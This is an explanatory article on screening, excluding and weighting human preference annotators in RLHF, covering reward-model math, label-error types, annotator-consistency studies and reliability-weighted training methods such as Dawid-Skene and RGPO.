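# Screening preference annotators for comprehension, time pressure, conflicts of interest and emotional state

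## How human preferences train a model, and what screening changes

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce answers that people prefer. Developers show people, called annotators, two answers to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. The two answers and the label for the preferred one form a preference pair, and developers use many thousands of these pairs to adjust the model. The method relies on the fact that most people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022 was an early landmark, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), treats InstructGPT's sequence of training stages as the standard one.

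Annotators are more likely to make mistakes when they have misread the instructions, are short of time, earn more if a particular answer wins, or are worn out after hours of reading disturbing text. Screening means using a measurement of the annotator or the annotation to decide how much a judgment counts in training. Exclusion removes an annotator or a judgment from the training data, while weighting keeps the judgment but changes how much it influences the result. The alternative is to keep every annotator and improve the task. Choosing among these options requires knowing how a single label affects the finished model.

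### Who the annotators are and what they see

Annotators range from online participants who do a few minutes' work to licensed professionals. Participants in *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), a study that recorded mouse movements while people compared answers, earned 3 dollars for a tutorial and ten pairs of answers. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) describes platforms that place doctors, lawyers and engineers with AI companies to teach and grade models.

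*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a public dataset from the chip company Nvidia, contains judgments on about 40,000 pairs of responses, made by more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries or regions. Each annotator saw a conversation and two possible next responses from different models, then picked one of seven options. Six ranged from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", with no option for a tie, and the seventh rejected both. Annotators also wrote a justification of 10 to 50 words for each choice. They could search the web but not use language models. An average item had about 2,600 characters of conversation and 1,700 in each response, so an annotator had to read roughly a thousand words to make an informed choice.

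Nvidia's procedure already included screening. Annotators of science questions needed a relevant degree, and annotators of code needed work experience in software engineering. Three to five people judged each pair, and Wang and colleagues kept the three judgments that agreed most. They discarded the pair if even those three differed by more than two points, or if anyone had rejected both responses. Apart from the entry requirements, these rules filter only by agreement between labels. They don't measure whether an annotator was hurried, tired or confused.

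Instructions differ too. Nvidia gave its annotators guidelines, such as penalizing a response in the wrong language. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) instructed its 3,603 annotators, in five countries, to rely solely on their own opinion. A screener can check a judgment against a guideline, but when the task is to report one's own taste, a label that looks odd may be correct.

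### From preference pairs to a score

The usual next step is to fit a reward model, a model trained on preference pairs to give any answer a score. Developers typically take a pretrained language model, remove its final layer and attach a component that outputs a single number. They then need a rule that connects scores to choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which makes the chance of preferring answer A to answer B a logistic function of the difference between their scores:

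$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing. The formula is more a convenience than a theory of human judgment. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends it because it yields a simple training loss, and treats it as a local approximation to a more complicated process.

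For the preference pair numbered $i$, write $r_i^+$ for the score of the answer the annotator chose and $r_i^-$ for the score of the other. Training adjusts the reward model to make the following sum, the loss, as small as possible:

$$L = -\sum_i w_i \, \log \sigma(r_i^+ - r_i^-)$$

A pair adds a lot to the loss when the reward model scores the rejected answer well above the chosen one. Screening changes the factor $w_i$, which is 1 for every pair in ordinary training. Excluding a pair sets its $w_i$ to 0, and weighting allows values between 0 and 1. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) proposes one weight per annotator, based on how consistently that person judges equivalent items.

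When many annotators judge the same pair, the best-fitting scores make $\sigma(r_A - r_B)$ equal to the weighted share of votes for A. If votes for A carry 80% of the weight, the fitted gap $r_A - r_B$ is $\log(0.8/0.2)$, or about 1.39.

The formula can also include a measure of each annotator's reliability. Liu and colleagues describe models in which the chance of preferring A is $\sigma(\beta(r_A - r_B))$, with a separate $\beta$ for each annotator. An annotator with $\beta = 0$ chooses at random, while one with a large $\beta$ follows the scores closely. Both approaches need an estimate of how good each annotator is, often from the labels themselves.

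### From scores to a trained language model

Once fitted, the reward model replaces the annotators. The language model writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of high-scoring answers. A penalty, with a strength usually written $\tau$, keeps the language model near its starting point. Without the penalty, training tends to find answers that score well because of flaws in the reward model. Liu and colleagues give repetitive and overlong answers as typical results. Labels therefore matter even when a reward model looks accurate on average, because optimization concentrates on the answers that the reward model overrates.

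Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It starts from a fact about the objective just described. For a given reward, the best possible language model $\pi^*$ has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\tau}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ an answer and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the starting model. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \tau \log\big(\pi^*(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both answers in a pair share a prompt, so that term cancels in $r_A - r_B$, leaving only probabilities that the two language models can compute. DPO puts this difference into the Bradley-Terry loss and trains the language model on it, so an annotator's mistake affects the language model without passing through a separate reward model. The weight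 $w_i$ goes in the same place as before. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) uses a weight that depends on how much reliable annotators agree about the pair.

Developers now supplement human labels with comparisons made by language models and, for mathematics and code, often with automatic checkers. These checkers do not measure qualities such as tone or helpfulness, though, and Anthropic states in its system card for Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model, that it engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection".

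### Random and systematic error

How much damage bad labels do depends on whether they point in the same direction. Suppose careful annotators prefer A to B 80% of the time, and suppose 30% of all labels come from people who click at random. The random clicks split evenly, so the observed share for A is

$$0.7 \times 0.80 + 0.3 \times 0.50 = 0.71$$

The fitted score gap falls from 1.39 to 0.90, but A still scores higher. These mistakes are random errors. They have no consistent direction, and their fluctuations shrink when many judgments are averaged.

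The smaller gap does make the trained model less likely to produce A rather than B. By the formula for $\pi^*$, with $\tau = 1$, a gap of 1.39 multiplies the odds of A over B by 4, and a gap of 0.90 multiplies them by about 2.4. The gap shrinks most when the preference is clear-cut. If careful annotators prefer A 99% of the time, the gap should be 4.6, and the same random clicking cuts it to 1.7. The reward model keeps the order of the answers but loses much of the difference between a decisive preference and a mild one.

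The random clickers might instead be people who share a misunderstanding. Perhaps they take "helpful" to mean "long", B is the longer answer, and they prefer A only 10% of the time. If they supply 30% of the labels, A's share drops to 59%. If they supply a fraction $g$, A's share is $0.8 - 0.7g$, which falls below one half once $g$ exceeds about 43%, and the reward model then scores B higher. This is systematic error, and more data makes it worse. When $g$ is one half, A gets 45% of the votes. B then leads by one standard error (the typical size of chance fluctuation) with a hundred labels, and by ten standard errors with ten thousand.

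The votes would add up the same way if the second group had understood everything and preferred long answers. The reversal would then fairly reflect what the pool prefers, and nobody could tell the two situations apart from the votes on this pair. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states more generally that pooling many evaluators' comparisons does not recover a neutral human preference. The result depends on whom the developers sampled and how they combined the answers.

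Task design can sometimes turn systematic error into random error. For example, if an annotator always clicks the left-hand answer, that habit produces random error when the software shuffles the answers' positions, as it did in *Tracing How Annotators Think*.

It is hard to establish which kind dominates in real data. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) applied an automatic error detector to HH-RLHF, an early public collection of human preferences from Anthropic, and flagged 38.97% of its 321,600 samples as potentially noisy. Such detectors look for labels that differ from a trained classifier's predictions, so the count may well include close calls and honest minority opinions. The count also doesn't show the direction of the errors.

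Ghafouri and colleagues found evidence that annotators' errors can lean in one direction. They took a dataset of prompts rated for harmfulness from 0 to 100 and split the annotators at the median level of inconsistency. The more consistent half gave ratings about 13 points higher on average. Errors scattered evenly around a common view would not produce that gap, though some of it may come from the scale, since a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Filtering out the highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The researchers did not train a reward model on the filtered ratings, so these results concern only the labels.

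Even random error may average out less well than the example suggests. Few pairs get a hundred labels, and Nvidia's pairs got three to five each. The reward model therefore has to do most of the averaging across similar pairs, but *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* warns that reward models tend to memorize erroneous patterns instead.

### What a screen costs

A screen that removes bad labels usually removes some good ones too. For example, 100 labels on one pair might include 30 random clicks and 70 labels from careful annotators who prefer A 80% of the time. The table shows A's expected share of the labels and how many standard errors that share is above an even split.

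| Labels kept | Share for A | Standard error | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 71% | 4.5 points | 4.6 standard errors |
| The 70 careful ones | 80% | 4.8 points | 6.3 standard errors |
| Half the careful ones (35) | 80% | 6.8 points | 4.4 standard errors |

Without a perfect screen, the developers would have to collect about 84 more unscreened labels to get the same certainty. A screen that catches every random click but also discards half the careful labels does slightly worse than no screen, at least for deciding which answer wins. It still centers the estimated gap on the right value, 1.39, so a developer who cares about the size of preferences might accept the loss. For deciding which answer wins, the screen breaks even when it keeps about 38 careful labels, which means it can discard up to about 45% of them before it does harm.

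That calculation favors the screen by assuming that it removes all the random clicks and that the careful labels lost along the way are a representative sample of the careful labels. The second assumption is doubtful in practice, because a reading test may remove competent people who are working in their second language, and a speed limit may remove experts. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that the fitted reward approximates the choice probabilities of the annotator population. Removing one sort of person therefore changes what the reward model estimates, so a screen meant to reduce random error can introduce systematic error.

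Buying more labels works about as well as screening when annotators click at random, so developers can choose whichever costs less. But if annotators share a misunderstanding, more labels from the same pool don't help, and developers have to screen annotators, reweight their labels or fix the task.

### Four conditions and three questions

Four conditions are most often given as reasons to doubt an annotator's judgment. Comprehension is whether the annotator understood the task and the answers. Time pressure is a limit or incentive that makes the annotator hurry. A conflict of interest means the annotator gains from a particular result. Emotional state covers temporary conditions such as mood, stress and fatigue. These conditions can produce different kinds of error. A conflict of interest almost by definition biases judgments in one direction. Time pressure might make annotators click at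 random, or it might lead many of them to the same shortcut, such as picking the longer answer.

Researchers first need to establish whether a screen for one of these conditions measures it. An annotator's response time is easy to record, but a quick answer can come from expertise as easily as from time pressure. Background questionnaires are not a reliable substitute, since Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioral variables explained little or none of the variation in annotators' inconsistency.

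The next question is whether the condition changes annotators' judgments. If tired annotators pick the same answers as rested ones, a developer has no reason to discard their judgments. If the judgments do change, the direction of the change matters as much as its size, for the reasons in the worked examples.

The last question is whether screening improves the model. Testing this requires training at least two models, one on the screened data and one on all of it. A third, trained after dropping the same number of labels at random, would separate the effect of the screen from the effect of having less data. The choice of test labels also matters, because a reward model trained on screened labels will tend to look better on test labels that passed the same screen. Few studies run this kind of test. Ghafouri and colleagues found that their filter reversed nearly a fifth of the verdicts on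 harm, but they leave open whether using it would improve a reward model.

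## The case for excluding unreliable annotators

The bluntest form of screening is to leave a judgment out, and there is a philosophical precedent for it. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, John Rawls (1951) proposed testing ethical principles against the verdicts of sensible people, so he had to decide which verdicts to use. He required that the person judging face no punishment for the verdict, gain nothing personally from it, look carefully into the facts, and feel certain of the answer. The verdict also had to be stable, meaning that competent people reach the same one on similar cases at other times and places. Rawls called the verdicts that meet these conditions "considered" judgments.

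In the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) set aside judgments made with hesitation and those given "when we are upset or frightened, or when we stand to gain". He thought such judgments were likely to be wrong or to give too much attention to our own interests.

Rawls's approach closely resembles annotator screening, but nothing suggests that AI developers took their methods from him, and his version is easier to defend. In *A Theory of Justice* a person sorts through their own judgments, whereas a developer discards other people's. The 1951 paper also rules out hypothetical cases and prefers cases that are not especially difficult. A developer can't be so selective, because a model needs guidance on hard cases too.

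Rawls refused to define a competent judge by the judge's verdicts in particular cases, because he later wanted to use those verdicts as evidence, and the argument would then be circular. A developer who removes annotators for disagreeing with the majority has the same problem, since the agreement among those who remain is no longer evidence that they are right.

### Labels with no preference behind them

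The strongest argument for exclusion starts from the fact that annotators must choose an answer even when they have no preference. Ghafouri and colleagues describe three possible states: the annotator prefers one answer, prefers the other, or has no preference. In the third case, there is no preference for the label to measure, so no method of combining labels can recover one.

Annotators without a preference can bias the results if the same feature leads many of them to the same choice, whereas random clicks would only dilute the other labels. Suppose a thousand annotators have no view about two greetings, and 60% click the longer one because it looks more thorough. The Bradley-Terry model turns that share into a score gap of $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. A thousand people with a real but mild liking for longer greetings would produce the same gap. Hiring more annotators would not remove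 this systematic error. Weighting the labels is no alternative to excluding them, because the right weight for a label with no preference behind it is zero.

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that, on many policy questions, people's answers at different times were almost uncorrelated. He called these responses non-attitudes. Later researchers found that the distribution of answers changes a lot when a survey adds a "don't know" option. Psychologists also found that people often form a preference only when asked. For instance, people choose differently when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of a 10% mortality rate.

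From this literature Ghafouri and colleagues derive four types of response, each with its own remedy.

| Type | What happens | Typical sign | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator has no preference but answers anyway | Answers to the same item change over time | Exclude, or give less weight |
| Constructed preference | The annotator builds a preference from whatever stands out | Answers change with the wording | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
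| Measurement artifact | The annotator misreads the task, or reads a criterion differently from others | Illogical answers, or items that work differently across groups | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | The annotator holds a real view, though perhaps an unsettled one | Mostly stable answers | Use for training |

The taxonomy supports a narrower policy than dropping unreliable annotators. Exclusion is the first remedy only for non-attitudes, which are specific to one person's answer about one item. The same person may have firm views about the next item.

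### How developers have selected annotators and labels

OpenAI chose annotators for InstructGPT in 2022 partly by testing whether they agreed with its own researchers. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked model answers, and the company looked for about 75% agreement with the researchers on each task. Candidates also had to score about 6 out of 7 on answers they wrote to sensitive prompts, and they reported which groups' sensitive content they felt able to recognize. This screening happened before any training data existed. It is close to what Rawls warned against, since it defines competence partly by the candidate's verdicts.

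OpenAI also hired a second group of annotators from the same vendors, without testing them, to evaluate the finished models. These annotators agreed with one another about 77% of the time, compared with about 73% for the selected group. This comparison provides no evidence that selection increased agreement, though it was not designed to evaluate the test.

Nvidia has instead filtered labels. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) describes the predecessor of the HelpSteer3 data, which used the same basic procedure. Annotators scored each pair from −3 to 3, with no zero. The researchers removed the 10% of tasks in which the three closest scores differed by more than two points, then a further 22% of samples because the average rounded to zero, leaving 7,118 pairs. These steps removed labels and whole tasks, so an annotator whose outlying label was removed could stay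 in the pool.

Wang and colleagues measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement rose from 0.489 to 0.843 after they removed outliers and widely spread tasks, and to 0.878 after they removed the near-zero averages. They take the final figure as a sign of good reliability.

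The filtered figures don't support that inference, though, because the filter alone can produce numbers of this size. Three people clicking at random on this scale can produce 216 combinations of scores. Sixty of those span two points or less, and the kappa among them is roughly 0.8. With five annotators, the spread rule never removes anything. The scale has no zero, so at least three of the five scores must fall on the same side, and any three scores on one side lie within two points of each other. The unfiltered figure of 0.489 is more informative, because it shows that the annotators were not guessing but still disagreed a good deal.

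### Inconsistent ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues examined two public datasets to find out whether annotators contradict themselves. One of them, PRISM, dates from late 2023 and contains conversations between people and 21 language models, with each answer rated from 1 to 100. The researchers looked for pairs of nearly identical prompts rated by the same person, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. Of these pairs, 136 (19.9%) were inconsistent, and they came from 103 annotators. An appendix gives 54.9% for the same threshold, so the share is at best a rough guide.

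More than half of the 136 pairs are weak evidence of inconsistency, because in 71 of them the model's answers were not identical. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) explain in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* that up to four models answer the opening prompt of each PRISM conversation, and the annotator rates every answer. The highest and lowest ratings within a conversation are typically 52 points apart. We would therefore expect somebody using the scale properly to rate two different answers 15 points apart.

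The other 65 pairs do involve identical prompts and answers, and in 44 of those the same model wrote both answers. These cases are harder to explain. One annotator rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the prompt "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The other answers shown may have affected the scores, since a plain greeting looks better beside a bad answer. Even so, a developer can learn very little about the greeting from ratings that span nearly the whole scale.

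Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 cases by hand into 25 non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, 4 measurement artifacts and 1 genuine but unsettled preference. In one constructed preference, a person rated a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54. The answer might seem balanced on one reading and evasive on another. In one measurement artifact, a model only repeated the user's question, and the annotator rated this 47 one time and 1 the other.

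The researchers coded all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes. They see this as support for the taxonomy, but it largely follows from their coding rules. They asked whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about the content, and they had already decided that nobody could for a greeting. They also coded only inconsistent pairs, so the 57% share of non-attitudes doesn't show how common they are in PRISM as a whole.

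If non-attitudes cluster in small talk, developers can remove the small talk instead of excluding annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend filtering out generic content for this reason.

The second dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which the same 100 people rated 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. No prompt appears twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared similar ones. They judged three pairs to be equivalent requests in different words, yet 16.7% of the paired ratings on these differed by more than 30 points. They judged one prompt to be clearly worse in four other pairs, where 7.9% of the paired ratings put the milder prompt at least 15 points higher.

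In the most extreme example, one prompt asks how to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and raise reactivity quickly while ignoring alarms, and another asks how to maximize power output by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. One annotator rated the first 100 and the second 0, and the average ratings were about 80 and 65. A nuclear engineer may see these as the same request, but a lay reader could easily take the first for sabotage and the second for aggressive engineering. Excluding a few erratic annotators would not remove a difference that much of the group shares.

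In contrast, a pair of prompts about reverse-engineering software had average ratings of 48 and 49, but 22% of annotators rated the two prompts more than 30 points apart. These individual differences nearly canceled out, as random errors do. Inattention is unlikely to explain all of them, because the dataset already excluded people who had failed attention checks.

### Do consistent annotators give better harm ratings?

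The most important result for exclusion is the 13-point gap in harm ratings between more and less consistent annotators in PluriHarms. It suggests that unreliable annotators pull the average toward leniency. Whether it really does depends on how Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency, which was not by asking anybody the same question twice. They sorted the prompts into themes, such as economic stability, and calculated a ratio for each annotator and theme:

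$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme}}{\text{average variance of equally large random sets of that annotator's ratings}}$$

A low ratio means that the annotator rates prompts on one theme alike, which the researchers interpret as a sign of stable preferences. But prompts on one theme are not equally harmful. Li and colleagues generated prompts at eleven levels, from harmless to unmistakably harmful, and chose a final set that covers the whole range. An annotator who notices these differences will have a higher ratio than one who reacts only to the topic.

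Dividing by the annotator's overall variance helps with the earlier worry about people who rate nearly everything close to 100. They have little variance within a theme, but also little overall, so the ratio isn't automatically low. However, the calculation doesn't hold the average rating fixed, and strictness can still lower the ratio. For a hypothetical example, suppose 100 of the 150 prompts belong to harm themes and the other 50 are harmless and belong to none.

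- A strict annotator gives every themed prompt 100 and every harmless prompt 0. The variance within themes is zero, so the ratio is 0. The average rating is 67.
- A lenient annotator gives 100 to the worse half of the prompts in each theme and 0 to everything else. The variance is 2,500 within themes and about 2,222 overall, so the ratio is about 1.1. The average rating is 33.

Both people would give the same ratings if asked again, but the strict one looks far more consistent and rates the prompts as more harmful on average. The example is simpler than real ratings, but it shows that the gap, and the correlation of −0.65 between the ratio and average harm ratings, could arise even if every annotator's ratings were stable. Properly retesting annotators on the same prompts would settle whether they are.

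Ghafouri and colleagues simulated panels of five annotators who decide by majority whether a prompt scores above 50. Drawing panels only from the more consistent half of the annotators changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and drawing them only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The paper's main text gives 18.6% for the effect of filtering, but that is close to the two counts added together (28 of 150), so 11.3% looks like the right figure for keeping only the more consistent annotators.

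Some of those 17 verdicts might have changed anyway. Li and colleagues aimed to draw nearly two-thirds of their prompts from the middle of the harm range, where a panel of five could easily reach either verdict. The simulation did not include a panel drawn from a random half of the annotators, which would have shown how many reversals to expect by chance.

Filtering annotators can change the labels without improving them. To show improvement, researchers need a standard other than the annotators' consistency. The intended harm levels could provide a rough one, since they correlate at 0.59 with the average human rating. If the more consistent half of annotators followed those levels more closely, that would be evidence for the filter. A developer might also choose the stricter labels because failing to recognize a dangerous request can cause serious harm. That is a decision about how cautious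 a model should be, and the developer can make it openly without calling the other annotators unreliable.

The data also give little basis for choosing whom to exclude. The ratios form a continuous spread with no separate cluster of bad annotators, and personal traits barely predict them. In the model that Ghafouri and colleagues fitted, differences between annotators account for only about 11% of the ratio's variance left unexplained by traits, while differences between themes account for about half. Inconsistency in this sense depends much more on the topic than on the person, which again favors removing or rewriting items. All of these results concern labels rather than trained models.

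### Asking the same person twice

Real retests avoid the problems of the ratio. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each session contained 60 comparisons. Six of them appeared twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their features shuffled. The analysis covers the 404 people who completed at least three sessions and passed every attention check.

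On average, people departed from their own usual answer 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. Someone clicking at random would depart from it about 34 to 38% of the time, not 50%, because the usual answer is whichever one the person gave more often. So on the hardest comparisons, people were roughly halfway between perfect stability and guessing. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, found that people changed their answers to controversial cases 10 to 18% of the time.

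In the kidney study, people who considered more of the patients' features changed their answers more often, and people who took longer to answer changed theirs somewhat more often. Excluding annotators who change their answers could therefore remove some of the more thoughtful ones while keeping people who look at only one feature.

Keswani and colleagues also trained models on the answers. Models fitted to one person's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. For a language model trained on everybody's choices together, the difference was 5 points. This shows that unstable people are harder to predict, as we'd expect if they contradict themselves, but not that including their answers makes a shared model worse. We also can't tell from the choices why people changed. Many came to rely on fewer features over the sessions, which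 could mean that they were tired or that they had worked out what mattered to them. Excluding them makes sense if they were tired, but if they had worked out what mattered, it would be better to discard only their early answers.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested a task closer to rating a chatbot than moral choices about kidneys are. Ten people compared pairs of AI responses, then compared the same pairs again after three days. They favored the same response 73.9% of the time when they had first called it "much better", and 58.6% of the time when they had called it "slightly better". The researchers then used only the "much better" judgments to test their models, much as Rawls set aside judgments made with hesitation. The sample is tiny, but the method is easy to apply, since annotators report how sure they are and everyone stays in the pool.

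The discarded judgments were noisy, but they still had some value and were far from non-attitudes. If we ignore the option of calling a tie, a person who repeats an answer 59% of the time gives their more usual answer about 71% of the time ($0.71^2 + 0.29^2 \approx 0.59$).

A retest can identify annotators who click at random. Suppose a developer repeats 20 comparisons, shuffles the positions and excludes anyone who gives the same answer fewer than 14 times. This catches 94% of random clickers and wrongly removes about 9% of people who would repeat their answers 80% of the time. The repeated items need to be ones on which a careful person would have a clear preference. If all 20 were close calls that honest annotators repeat only 59% of the time, the same rule would remove roughly four in five of those annotators.

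The cost of repeating items depends on how many each annotator rates. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8% of items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. In their example, five annotators rate 2,000 items each, and the repeats add $250 to a $5,000 budget. Nvidia's HelpSteer3 annotators supplied only about 19 to 31 labels each on average, so 15 to 20 repeats would have increased their work by about half or more.

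Even an affordable retest finds random error but misses shared misunderstandings, a serious limitation that Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge. An annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "long" will give the same answer every time and pass.

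## The case for weighting annotators instead of excluding them

Supporters of weighting argue that reliability is a matter of degree, so an annotator's influence should vary with it. A rule that excludes anyone who repeats fewer than 14 of 20 answers discards the judgments of an annotator who repeats 13 and gives full weight to those of one who repeats 14, although the two annotators probably differ very little.

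Even a mediocre annotator's votes are useful. Suppose one answer in each pair is better, and an annotator picks it 60% of the time. A cutoff at 70% would exclude this annotator, yet a majority vote of eleven such annotators is right about 75% of the time if their mistakes are independent. With independent mistakes, the best way to combine votes is to weight an annotator of accuracy $p$ by $\log\big(p/(1-p)\big)$. This weight is 0 for someone who guesses, 0.41 at 60% and 2.20 at 90%, so it takes six 60% annotators in agreement to outvote one 90% annotator.

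A voting weight of this kind affects which answer wins a pair, while the training weight $w_i$ in the loss controls how much that pair influences the model. Some methods set only one of these weights, and others set both.

### Estimating reliability without an answer key

Developers rarely know how accurate their annotators are, because nobody has recorded the right answers. The same problem arises when doctors take patient histories. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate each doctor's error rates without knowing the patient's true response.

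Their method describes each annotator by a confusion matrix, a table with a row for each possible true label and a column for each label the annotator might give. The entry in row A and column B is the chance that the annotator says B when the truth is A. The method then alternates between inferring the labels and grading the annotators:

1. Start with a provisional answer for every pair, such as the share of votes for each option.
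2. Treat those answers as true and fill in each annotator's matrix by counting. A pair that currently looks 70% likely to be A counts as 0.7 of an A and 0.3 of a B.
3. Use the matrices to recalculate how likely each answer is for every pair.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

Step 3 is Bayes' rule. Write $\pi_t$ for how common the true label $t$ is overall, $y_j$ for the label that annotator $j$ gave, and $C^{(j)}$ for that annotator's matrix. Then

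$$P(t \mid \text{labels}) \propto \pi_t \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_j}$$

For example, suppose annotators with accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60% vote A, B and B, and A and B are equally common. If A is correct, the chance of these votes is $0.9 \times 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.144$. If B is correct, it is $0.1 \times 0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.036$. The majority votes for B, but the odds are 4 to 1 for A. Weighting each vote by the annotator's accuracy would still choose B, by 1.2 to 0.9.

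The accuracies come from the pattern of agreement. If two annotators make independent mistakes, they agree more often than half the time by $2(p_1 - \tfrac12)(p_2 - \tfrac12)$. The 90% annotator therefore agrees with each of the others 58% of the time, while those two agree with each other only 52% of the time. Writing $e_{12}$ for the amount by which annotators 1 and 2 exceed 50% agreement, we can solve for the first annotator's accuracy:

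$$\left(p_1 - \tfrac12\right)^2 = \frac{e_{12}\, e_{13}}{2\, e_{23}} = \frac{0.08 \times 0.08}{2 \times 0.02} = 0.16$$

This gives $p_1 = 0.9$ without an answer key. It also gives 0.1, because three people with accuracies of 10%, 40% and 40% would agree equally often. To choose between them, we have to assume that most annotators do better than chance. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, warn that the method cannot separate truth from lies if too many annotators are adversarial.

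A matrix can also represent habits that a single accuracy score hides. As Passonneau and Carpenter explain, someone who says A 90% of the time regardless of the true answer has two identical rows, so their votes cancel out of the calculation. But a biased annotator can still be informative. If someone says B half the time when B is true but only 5% of the time when A is true, a B vote from that person multiplies the odds of B by 10.

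*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) tested this advantage on twelve simulated annotators, two of them adversarial, who missed true positives more often than they raised false alarms. With three labels per item, majority voting and voting with one reliability weight per person both recovered 79.4% of the true labels, while the Dawid-Skene method recovered 88.1%.

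The matrix can capture fewer annotator biases when the data are preference pairs. Its rows and columns usually stand for the first answer, a tie and the second answer, so it can capture a habit of clicking the first answer or overusing ties. It can't capture a bias toward long answers, because the longer answer sometimes comes first and sometimes second.

### Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization

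Huang and colleagues applied the Dawid-Skene method to language model training. Their Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO) infers whether each pair's true label is the first answer, the second answer or a tie, then drops the ties and trains on the other inferred labels.

RGPO then sets a training weight for each remaining pair. An annotator's reliability is the average of the diagonal entries in their matrix. Let $P$ be the share of votes for one answer, with each vote weighted by reliability and tie votes left out. The training weight depends on how lopsided that share is:

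$$s = 1 + P\log_2 P + (1-P)\log_2(1-P), \qquad w = \tfrac12\big(\tanh(s/\lambda) + 1\big)$$

Here $s$ is 1 when everyone agrees and 0 when the vote splits evenly. In the main setting, $\lambda = 1$, the weight $w$ is 0.88 for a unanimous pair and 0.50 for an evenly split pair. This weighting is mild, since the split pair keeps more than half the influence of the unanimous pair.

Huang and colleagues used two datasets with several human judgments per pair, MultiPref (10,461 pairs and 227 annotators) and Nvidia's HelpSteer2 data (11,824 pairs). They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 using DPO and two related algorithms, SimPO and IPO. Two benchmarks measured how often a language model judge preferred the trained model's answers to those of an older GPT-4 model. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 general instructions and also reports a win rate corrected for answer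 length. Arena-Hard has 500 difficult queries.

These results concern trained models, and RGPO raised the score in 32 of 36 comparisons. For Llama-3 trained with DPO on MultiPref, the Arena-Hard win rate rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. All four declines were for Qwen. On MultiPref, its Arena-Hard score fell from 78.2% to 77.1% with DPO and from 81.3% to 80.9% with IPO. On HelpSteer2, its raw AlpacaEval scores with the same two algorithms fell by about half a point.

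Some of the largest gains only recovered performance lost in training. Before any preference training, Llama-3 won 36.9% of Arena-Hard comparisons. SimPO on HelpSteer2 cut that to 6.1%, and RGPO brought it back to 26.1%, still well below the starting point.

Huang and colleagues also removed each part of RGPO in turn and tried a simpler filter that discards labels that annotators had marked "not confident" or "random guess". The table gives win rates for Llama-3 with DPO on MultiPref.

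| Training data | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 39.5% | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Filter by stated confidence | 38.7% | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| Training weights, no reliability estimates | 39.0% | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| Inferred labels, no training weights | 40.1% | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Full RGPO | 40.7% | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Training weights used without reliability estimates did worse than plain DPO on Arena-Hard, and most of the gain came from the inferred labels. When the researchers weighted more strongly, using $s$ itself as the training weight so that evenly split pairs got zero weight, the length-corrected score fell to 35.5%, no better than plain DPO. The researchers attribute this to weights that were too small overall to train the model well.

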